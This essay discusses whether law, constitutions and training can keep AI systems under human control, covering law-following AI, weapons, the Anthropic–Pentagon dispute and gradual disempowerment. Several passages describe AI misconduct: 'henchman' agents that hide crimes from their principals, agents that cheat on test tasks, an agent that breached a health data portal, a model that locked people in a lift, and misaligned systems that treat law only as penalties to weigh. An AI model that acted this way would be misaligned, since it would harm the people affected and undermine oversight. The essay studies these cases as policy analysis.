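One proposed safeguard is to design AI systems to obey the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, support this idea but raise the objection that AI systems that help to make law may end up writing the rules that govern them, without any legitimate authority to do so. Obeying the law would then do little to keep them under human control. The paper compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the agency meant to restrain it.

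A system with influence over cryptocurrency rules, for example, might relax them to make its own transactions easier. But machines can gain influence over rules without scheming for it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the models' behaviour, credits several Claude models as contributors, and Kolt observes that they took part because people invited them.

Human legislators also live under the laws they write, so circularity alone can't be the problem. But a drafting system doesn't face the pressures that legislators do. Voters can remove legislators, and legislators who pass a bad law have to raise their children under it.

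Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the part AI plays in lawmaking, so that humans keep the consequential decisions and can step in when necessary. However, it is hard to tell which decisions are consequential. A bill might require human approval for every "autonomous" action but, forty pages later, define the word to exclude any system with a monitoring program attached. A legislator who relied on an AI summary would probably never see the definition. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that barred AI systems from drafting any law that regulates AI. Even that rule would be hard to enforce, since a human aide could paste in a paragraph written by AI. It would also deprive legislators of help in the field they understand least.

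Citizens might hand over power to machines even if legislators didn't. Wright says robots could disproportionately affect elections without being allowed to vote, because voters might feel intimidated by advisers that seemed almost inconceivably knowledgeable. He doesn't assume that rival machines would cancel out each other's influence. He wants people to avoid both contempt for expertise and undeserved deference to it, and he cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts are often little better than guesses.

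The effect doesn't require many voters. If 10% of voters follow one AI system's advice and the rest split evenly, the side it recommends wins by 55% to 45%. Wright's remedy also depends on the machines being overrated. If their advice is better, deference is harder to criticise, but a voter who defers for that reason has still given up some of her share in governing. A constitution can hardly forbid this, since she is free to take advice from her priest or her newspaper. The secret ballot doesn't prevent it either, because it protects her from threats but not from persuasion.

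### Free speech and the right to compute

Constitutional rights can also make machines harder to regulate. In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in *Siri-ously?* that American free speech law might protect the output of advanced AI. Judges often defend free speech by pointing to its value for listeners and the danger of government censorship, and neither reason requires a human speaker.

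Peter Salib would let machines own property and make contracts, but in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) he argued against free speech protection for what they produce. A developer doesn't choose the words a chatbot produces for a particular user, and usually doesn't know what they will be. Salib therefore concluded that those words are not the developer's speech. He also argued that the machine has no free speech right of its own.

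A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether it was.

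When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on chatbots that tell people how to vote would have to pass this test if chatbot output counted as speech. Kolt and colleagues accept that free speech protections might also limit rules that require developers to show that their systems obey the law.

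Montana applied a similar test to computing in its Right to Compute Act of 2025. The state may restrict people's lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but officials would also need to show that the restriction was necessary, which is difficult when the danger has not yet appeared. The law does require operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

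Speech and compute rights belong to people and companies, not machines, and in practice they would strengthen the owners of AI against legislatures. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) wrote that the key question for law, at least at that early stage, was how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when machines create benefits or cause injuries. This question is also useful for weapons, where "human control" may mean control by very few people.

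### Whose finger is on the button?

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These are political statements that courts cannot enforce and inspectors do not verify. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have denied funding for any nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

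In the United States, the president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress or anybody else. The Constitution has not kept presidents from sharing this power. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

A president who kept the decision for himself might still have only minutes to make it, relying on information from the warning systems. In 1983 Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If software took over Petrov's job, a human leader would still make the final decision, so both presidents would still be keeping their promise.

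Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have been discussing them for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

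The members instead asked a group of experts to draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward". The consensus rule will still apply when the draft is finished, so any member could then stop it from becoming a binding protocol.

A treaty on fully autonomous weapons might also fail to cover the way armies use AI. Fox News reported that the American military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran and maintains that humans make the final decisions. If they do, these tools are not fully autonomous weapons, even if an officer has only a few seconds to approve each target.

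### A company's limits on an army

Anthropic's contracts with the American military prohibited it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems created a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

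A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The case depended on a 2018 law about the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law concerned the company's actions, not its motives. Anthropic denied having a remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

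Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covered only deliberate subversion, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result in August on a parallel designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim" and noted that the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Washington court said it did not dispute that ruling under the narrower law.

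On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

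Both sides wanted humans to control Claude but disagreed about which humans. The government has a serious argument that voters choose a president, not the managers of a software company, to run the military. A supplier that can limit what an army does for good reasons could later do so for bad ones. But rulers have always had to reckon with people who might refuse to help them, and a company that refuses to supply a tool for mass surveillance does what a conscientious clerk or soldier might have done. If the government can punish such refusals, it removes a check on its power just as software is replacing the clerks who might have refused.

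Congress could decide by statute whether the military may use AI for these purposes. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law, and a statute would apply to every supplier's model, whatever the contract allowed. The decision would also be made by people whom voters can remove. But Congress would have to find out about violations, and much of the evidence would be secret.

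### Few amendments

Legislators have proposed very few constitutional amendments on AI, and the best-known American ones would not reserve public power for humans. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced an amendment that would limit constitutional rights to natural persons. It is aimed at corporations, but it would also deny those rights to AI systems and weaken AI companies' claims to free speech. A 2025 proposal in New Hampshire would have added a right to compute to the state constitution, which would have made AI harder to regulate. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity from new technology, but the amendment does not address whether machines may govern people.

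This is partly because amendments are hard to pass. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The most recent one, ratified in 1992, had been pending since 1789.

Drafting one would also be difficult. A clause that allowed only natural persons to serve as judges would be easy to check, but a judge could comply with it by signing whatever her software wrote. A ban on using AI to write judgments would address that problem, but nobody could reliably tell from the text of a judgment whether she had obeyed it. The constitution could also require judges to explain their rulings aloud in open court and answer the lawyers' questions without assistance. This would make it hard for a judge to hide that she hadn't understood her own judgment. But judges would get through fewer cases, so people would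 wait longer for a hearing.

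## Can machines be made to obey the law?

A rule that makes judges explain their rulings aloud constrains the judges, not the software they use. Engineers could instead try to build legal limits into the software, so that it refuses illegal orders from anyone.

In a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov imagined robots bound by three laws. They may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. Even with this ranking, it can be unclear what the laws allow. Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, asks whether they would allow self-driving cars, which could prevent thousands of deaths a year but put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work. The answer depends on whether losing a job counts as harm.

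*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given Asimov's laws and played a robot operating a lift. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. The model had followed a plausible reading of the first law, but a human operator who locked the couple in could face a charge of false imprisonment.

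### Loyal, but within the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI systems can now read statutes and court rulings as they stand, so nobody needs to translate the law into code rule by rule, as legal scholars once assumed. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design agents that comply. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but would refuse to break the law for them.

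They would start with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for injuries, rather than insist on obedience to every law, because an agent's refusal to commit murder matters much more than its refusal to jaywalk. They are unsure how much legal risk an agent should be allowed to take when the law is unclear. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

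An agent could have these duties without having any rights. The law already separates the two for small children, who have rights but few duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds an analogue in Spain's entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. The proposal therefore allows machines to remain property, though Utah's ban on AI personhood might be an obstacle because it also covers obligations. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the troubling precedent for duties without rights. They also wonder whether a society could keep withholding rights from agents once it depended on them.

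Many crimes require a state of mind, and people disagree about whether a machine has one. A person commits fraud only if she knows that what she says is false, or is reckless about whether it is true. One option is to drop the mental element, so that a machine complies with fraud law if it never makes false statements to get somebody's property. Another is to ask whether a reasonable person with the machine's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

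### Henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal but does not care about the law. It obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In Hart's terms, it responds to the penalty without accepting the rule.

An AI henchman could be a better accomplice than any human. It would have no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence. The principal could erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes from him so that he could truthfully deny knowing about them. Most people would be horrified to find that their AI agent had seriously hurt somebody on their behalf, but many might not mind if it broke minor rules.

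The danger is greater in government, where the law relies heavily on officials' fear of personal consequences. Suppose a prisoner will lose some of his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it because it is not a legal person. He can't sue the medical staff, because the forged note deceived them. In some states he can't sue the state either, because it is immune, so he has nobody to sue.

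Law-following agents would also bring back some of the refusals that a ruler avoids by replacing clerks and soldiers with software. But they would refuse only illegal orders, and a ruler may be able to change the law first. In March 1933, with storm troopers in the chamber and the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament. An agent bound by German law the next day would have had to decide whether that statute was valid. If it accepted the statute, it would have carried out orders that a clerk with a conscience might have refused.

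### Who would answer for a lawless agent?

Legislators could place the duty on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. The mildest version would apply after harm has occurred. For instance, a court might treat using a henchman as negligence in itself and make the user pay for any resulting injury.

O'Keefe and colleagues think this would be too weak where the stakes are high, because victims may never discover what an agent did and immunity protects many officials. Insurance weakens it further, because a company insured against its agents' misconduct has less to fear from a lawsuit. The insurer then has to discipline the company by charging more to cover dangerous agents. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, insurers have tried this with computer security and do not seem to have improved it much.

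In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) demand that officials verify that an AI agent will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before they entrust it with government power. The law already applies similar checks to people and companies. The FBI generally doesn't hire people with felony convictions, and American courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

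Other measures would make a henchman less useful. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a henchman had talked them into, and could set aside its official decisions. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent without a certificate of good conduct. Chip makers might be able to design hardware that runs only certified agents. These measures don't depend on the henchman's willingness to obey, but they require somebody to identify it.

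### Law as a floor

AI alignment means making AI systems act as somebody intends. Developers can try to align a system with its user's wishes, but some users are criminals. Developers can also add moral limits of their own, but people who disagree with those morals will object. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, and critics accused the company of imposing its politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws passed by a democratic legislature are a more legitimate source of limits than the values of a company's staff. People also largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

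Kolt and colleagues describe a wider programme, legal alignment, that uses law in three ways. Developers can train systems to comply with legal rules, as O'Keefe's group proposes. They can interpret a company's own rules for its models with the methods judges use for unclear texts. They can also copy legal relationships. For example, an employee given an ambiguous instruction must sometimes ask what her employer meant, and an AI agent could have the same duty. Kolt and colleagues regard obedience to law as a minimum that leaves room for other safeguards, and say it cannot replace regulation or liability for the people who build and use AI.

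It can be hard to say which law is the minimum. An agent might run on a server in Ireland for a Texan company and send messages to a customer in Japan, and the three countries might disagree about whether it may send them. Even within one country, the agent needs a way to handle unsettled questions, such as predicting what a court would decide. But its prediction must ignore the possibility of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, because none of these would make the act legal. Some rules that bind governments never reach a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict.

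The law has the advantage of built-in procedures for correction. When a legislature amends a statute, the requirements for every law-following system change too, though engineers still have to make sure the systems follow the amended version.

### A constitution for a model

Several developers already govern their models with written rules. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the training method it published in 2022 shows how a text can shape a model's behavior.

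Engineers start with a model trained to be helpful even when a request is harmful, and collect its answers to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the engineers train a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and further training rewards the kind of answer the judge model picks. The finished model doesn't need to look up the constitution, because the training has changed its weights.

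Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document that mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants. Claude uses this document to write training examples and rank possible answers.

The 2026 constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of AI development, and to put this ahead of its other ethical values when they conflict. Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to resist correction. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the soldiers and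 officials whose cooperation such seizures have always needed, and asks it to value checks on power even where current law doesn't require them. On paper, this addresses the problem of the clerk in 1933 better than obedience to law alone.

Anthropic's constitution is weak as a constitution in the political sense. Company employees wrote it, and the hundreds of millions of people who live with the results have no vote on it. Anthropic can amend it at any time, without the supermajorities needed to amend the American constitution. There is no separate court, since Anthropic also trains the model, judges the results and decides what to do about failures. Hobbes's argument about rulers applies here, because a company that can rewrite its own rules isn't bound by them. Anthropic itself warns that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead.

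The document relies partly on the law for its authority. It gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety, on the grounds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude. A legislature could therefore give the final say to someone else.

### Do models agree on what a rule means?

He and colleagues tested how consistently models apply such rules. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and reworded each as a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five freely available models then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

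For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that answers must show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, because if each model independently strayed from the usual reading in only 13% of cases, at least one would do so in about half of them. To reach 85%, each would have to stray in about 32% of cases. Much of the disagreement probably comes from applying broad principles to everyday conversations, since it is hard to judge whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

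The researchers then tested the five rules that caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. This time they also told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve methods adapted from ones judges use, such as reading the words narrowly or considering the rule's purpose. Giving all five models the same method usually reduced disagreement, but some methods worked for one rule and not for another.

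Rewording the rules helped more. For this experiment, one model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different method each time. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all twelve judgments match, to 1, when they split evenly. The rule about threats to humanity scored 0.413 on average, roughly what it would have scored if one of the twelve judgments had differed in every conversation. A reworded version, to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity, scored 0.033.

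Part of the gain may come from weakening the rules. When a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture was changed to say that they must not "promote or condone" it, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the soup recipe clearly satisfies only the new version. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what a rule's writer intended.

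### Do they obey it?

AI models know the law better than they used to, but knowing it doesn't ensure that they will obey it. An OpenAI model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. The five results below include the lowest and the highest.

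| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating on a task is not necessarily illegal, and agents may behave differently in ordinary work. Still, the spread shows that misconduct is not a fixed property of the technology. The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict how it will behave. Even an agent that matched the best result at work, cheating in 0.8% of runs, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs if each run were independent.

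Authorities may not learn of a breach by an AI agent for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

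A person who deliberately did the same could face prosecution, but the agent can't be prosecuted, and its developer may never have intended the breach. A law could require companies to report such incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. That would speed up disclosure, but companies would still have to discover the incidents, which requires keeping records of what their agents do and having a person or another system check them.

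### Is the law redundant or useless?

One objection to writing legal rules for machines is that the rules are unnecessary if engineers can make machines obey, and pointless if engineers can't. In 2022, a reader raised the first half of this objection with O'Keefe in the comments on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*. The reader argued that if a law is obviously a good idea, a machine that follows human preferences will do what it requires anyway. O'Keefe answered that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives.

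A better answer is that people's preferences conflict. Suppose a landlord tells his agent to lock out a tenant who is late with the rent. An engineer who could make the agent perfectly obedient would still have to choose whether it should serve the landlord, protect the tenant or follow the engineer's own idea of fairness. In many places, the law requires the landlord to go to court first. That choice was made by legislators whom both sides could vote for, and the engineer has no comparable authority to make a different one. Perfect engineering would make the content of the law more important, because no tired clerk or sympathetic policeman would be there to soften a bad rule.

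The other half of the objection is harder to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that present training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its makers intend, including obeying the law. A misaligned system could treat the law as a henchman does, but weigh the penalties against its own goals. It would use the written rule only to predict what might provoke people.

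But the rule also applies to people. It can forbid an agency to deploy the system, make the system's owner pay for the damage and cancel what the system has done. Pasquale addresses his four laws of robotics to the people who build robots, and one of them requires every system to show who made, controls and owns it. That would help only while somebody could still stop the system or take the owner's money.

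In practice, obedience will probably be partial, as it is in Gray Swan's tests, and liability gives companies a reason to improve it. Suppose a firm uses agents for 1,000 jobs and each illegal act does $50,000 of damage. An agent that breaks the law in 8% of jobs causes $4 million of damage, and one that breaks it in 0.8% causes $400,000. If the firm must pay for the damage, it should be willing to spend up to $3.6 million more on the better agent, but if the victims bear the loss, it has no financial reason to spend more.

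A government agency with immunity is like a firm that never pays damages, so a regulator would need to test its AI agents before deployment rather than rely on liability. About 3,000 test runs without a breach would give the regulator 95% confidence that an agent breaks the law in fewer than one job in a thousand. Software can complete that many runs in an afternoon, but the result is useful only if the agent behaves the same way after deployment.

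## Do economic and military competition wear legal limits down?

A few thousand test runs cost a regulator little, but most limits on machines impose heavier burdens. An agency that keeps trained people in reserve has to pay them every year, and an army that waits for a human decision may fire second. Whoever accepts these burdens may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Legislators may then repeal the limits, or weaken them with exceptions and delays, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Officials may stop enforcing the limits, and companies may move to avoid them, as software-run firms could by registering in another state.

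The strength of this pressure depends on how much a limit disadvantages the country that adopts it. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. If the first grows by 2.9% a year because of its limits on AI and the second by 3%, the second will take about 700 years to become twice as large as the first. If the growth rates are 3% and 20%, it will take less than five years.

### The cloning comparison

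Hubbard gave three reasons why restricting a technology is difficult. A ban has to work worldwide, or somebody will develop the technology somewhere. Technology also develops gradually, so there may be no obvious point to stop. And it is often very useful to both its developers and the public. He doubted that people would unite behind restrictions until a machine showed that it was self-conscious and wanted to own itself, and by then it might be too late.

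His example was human reproductive cloning, which nine in ten Americans opposed in a 2001 poll. Many countries banned it, often with exceptions for research, but the US Congress passed no ban because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United Nations abandoned plans for a worldwide treaty for similar reasons, and in 2005 its General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

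Yet thirty years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human baby. Scientists in Shanghai have cloned monkeys, so the obstacle is probably not just technical. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that record in humans would cause many miscarriages and probably go to prison. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he produced gene-edited babies in 2018. Few people want a clone, and a cloned child would give a country no advantage over its rivals, since the child would take eighteen years to grow up and have ordinary abilities.

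Cloning continued where it was useful. In 2013, researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Restraint has held without a treaty, which counts against Hubbard's pessimism, but it has held where breaking it would bring little benefit. By contrast, a company that breaks a limit on AI might profit within weeks.

### How people could lose their leverage

Competition could also weaken the people who would defend the limits. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any machine seizing power. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them by being necessary, because an institution that needs people's work has to keep them alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook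 because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a firm that replaces its workers with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. Minimum wages and payroll taxes add to the pressure because they apply to people but not to software. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages shrink, people lose influence over what the economy produces.

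Ideas have needed people to believe and spread them, which has limited harmful ones. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to other communities. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread even if it harmed everyone who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point.

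States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all of these needs. The result would resemble what happens when a ruler replaces his clerks and soldiers with machines, but nobody would have to plan it. One minister might automate an office to save money, and another might automate an army because a neighbouring country had done so.

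Voters could try to use the state to repair the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income. But citizens would then rely for food on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. People might remain rich under these conditions, but in the worst case machines would outbid them for land and energy.

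*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment might lead voters to interrupt progress while they still could. Other critics reply that people could own shares in AI companies, and that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them of the danger. An early warning would help, but if it came late, a citizen might learn from her AI that the government no longer needed her and have no way to make the government respond.

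Pensioners are a better counterexample. Governments in rich countries spend more on pensions than on education, largely because pensioners vote. But the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who respect the result are still human.

In a comment on Kulveit's online post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He gave the example of the aristocracy, whose influence declined with the industrial revolution, which few people today regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans and became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, while nothing in the scenario guarantees humans an equal place afterwards.

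### Are AI states like oil states?

Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than their peers, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." Part of the explanation is political, since rulers who depend on domestic revenue have to bargain more with society than rulers who live on outside income (*Statehood Without Capacity*, 2026). In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will similarly lose their reasons to invest in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because people still have to pump and guard it.

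The record of oil states is mixed. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea cut infant mortality only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

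Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats facing a credible threat of revolt built welfare states to keep the peace. This explanation is not very reassuring, because AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Drago and Laine suggest watching how closely a government's sources of revenue come to resemble those of a resource state. But by their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, and the results have been very different. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering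 oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

Some scholars doubt that there is a political curse at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries back to 1800 and reported in 2011 that relying more on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of AI on democracy will depend partly on whether its profits go to governments or stay with private firms. (There is also an economic version of the curse, in which oil crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support it.)

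The evidence from Norway suggests that good institutions can survive when the state has a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But even the richest oil state employs human police, so this evidence can't show whether good institutions would survive if the state needed no citizens for anything.

### Does the law itself permit the harm?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that the law would protect the public even if governments enforced it. He calls it "venture legalism" when companies develop AI under the law's protection while others bear the harm. He points out that law has often authorised harm. Until the 1990s, for instance, a husband in England could rape his wife without legal consequences.

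Veitch expects a further stage that he calls "a-legality", in which autonomous systems act in ways that courts cannot classify as either legal or illegal. These systems are not legal persons and do not respond to punishment, so applying the law directly to them would be pointless. The same is true of horses, but courts can make a horse's owner pay for the damage it does. The problem Veitch describes is more serious for systems that nobody owns or that officials cannot trace. He discusses software agents that control their own money and run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. These agents would be hard to stop, but they would still need computers and electricity, and a court could easily classify a theft by one of them as illegal.

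His argument about venture legalism is stronger. In 2025 he gave the example of companies that had copied text and images from the internet to train their models, and observed that no court had yet ruled against them. The law has since had some effect. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), an appeals court ruled in September that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, and Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. But two California judges found in 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, and Anthropic settled after it had used the books.

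Veitch also argues that making AI accountable would require abandoning basic elements of modern law such as property and legal personality. Two reforms that restricted profitable technologies but left property law in place are evidence against this. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the leading manufacturer expected to sell the substitutes. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before they can sell it. Testing takes years, but no company can get ahead by skipping it because all of them need the same approval.

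A similar rule could work for AI products that need permission to enter a large market. It would have less effect on systems that a company or an army uses internally.

Military limits have a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases until 2001. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China. Inspectors could confirm that missiles were being destroyed, but copies of a program are much harder to count.

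### A promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up with them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped commitments. They reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

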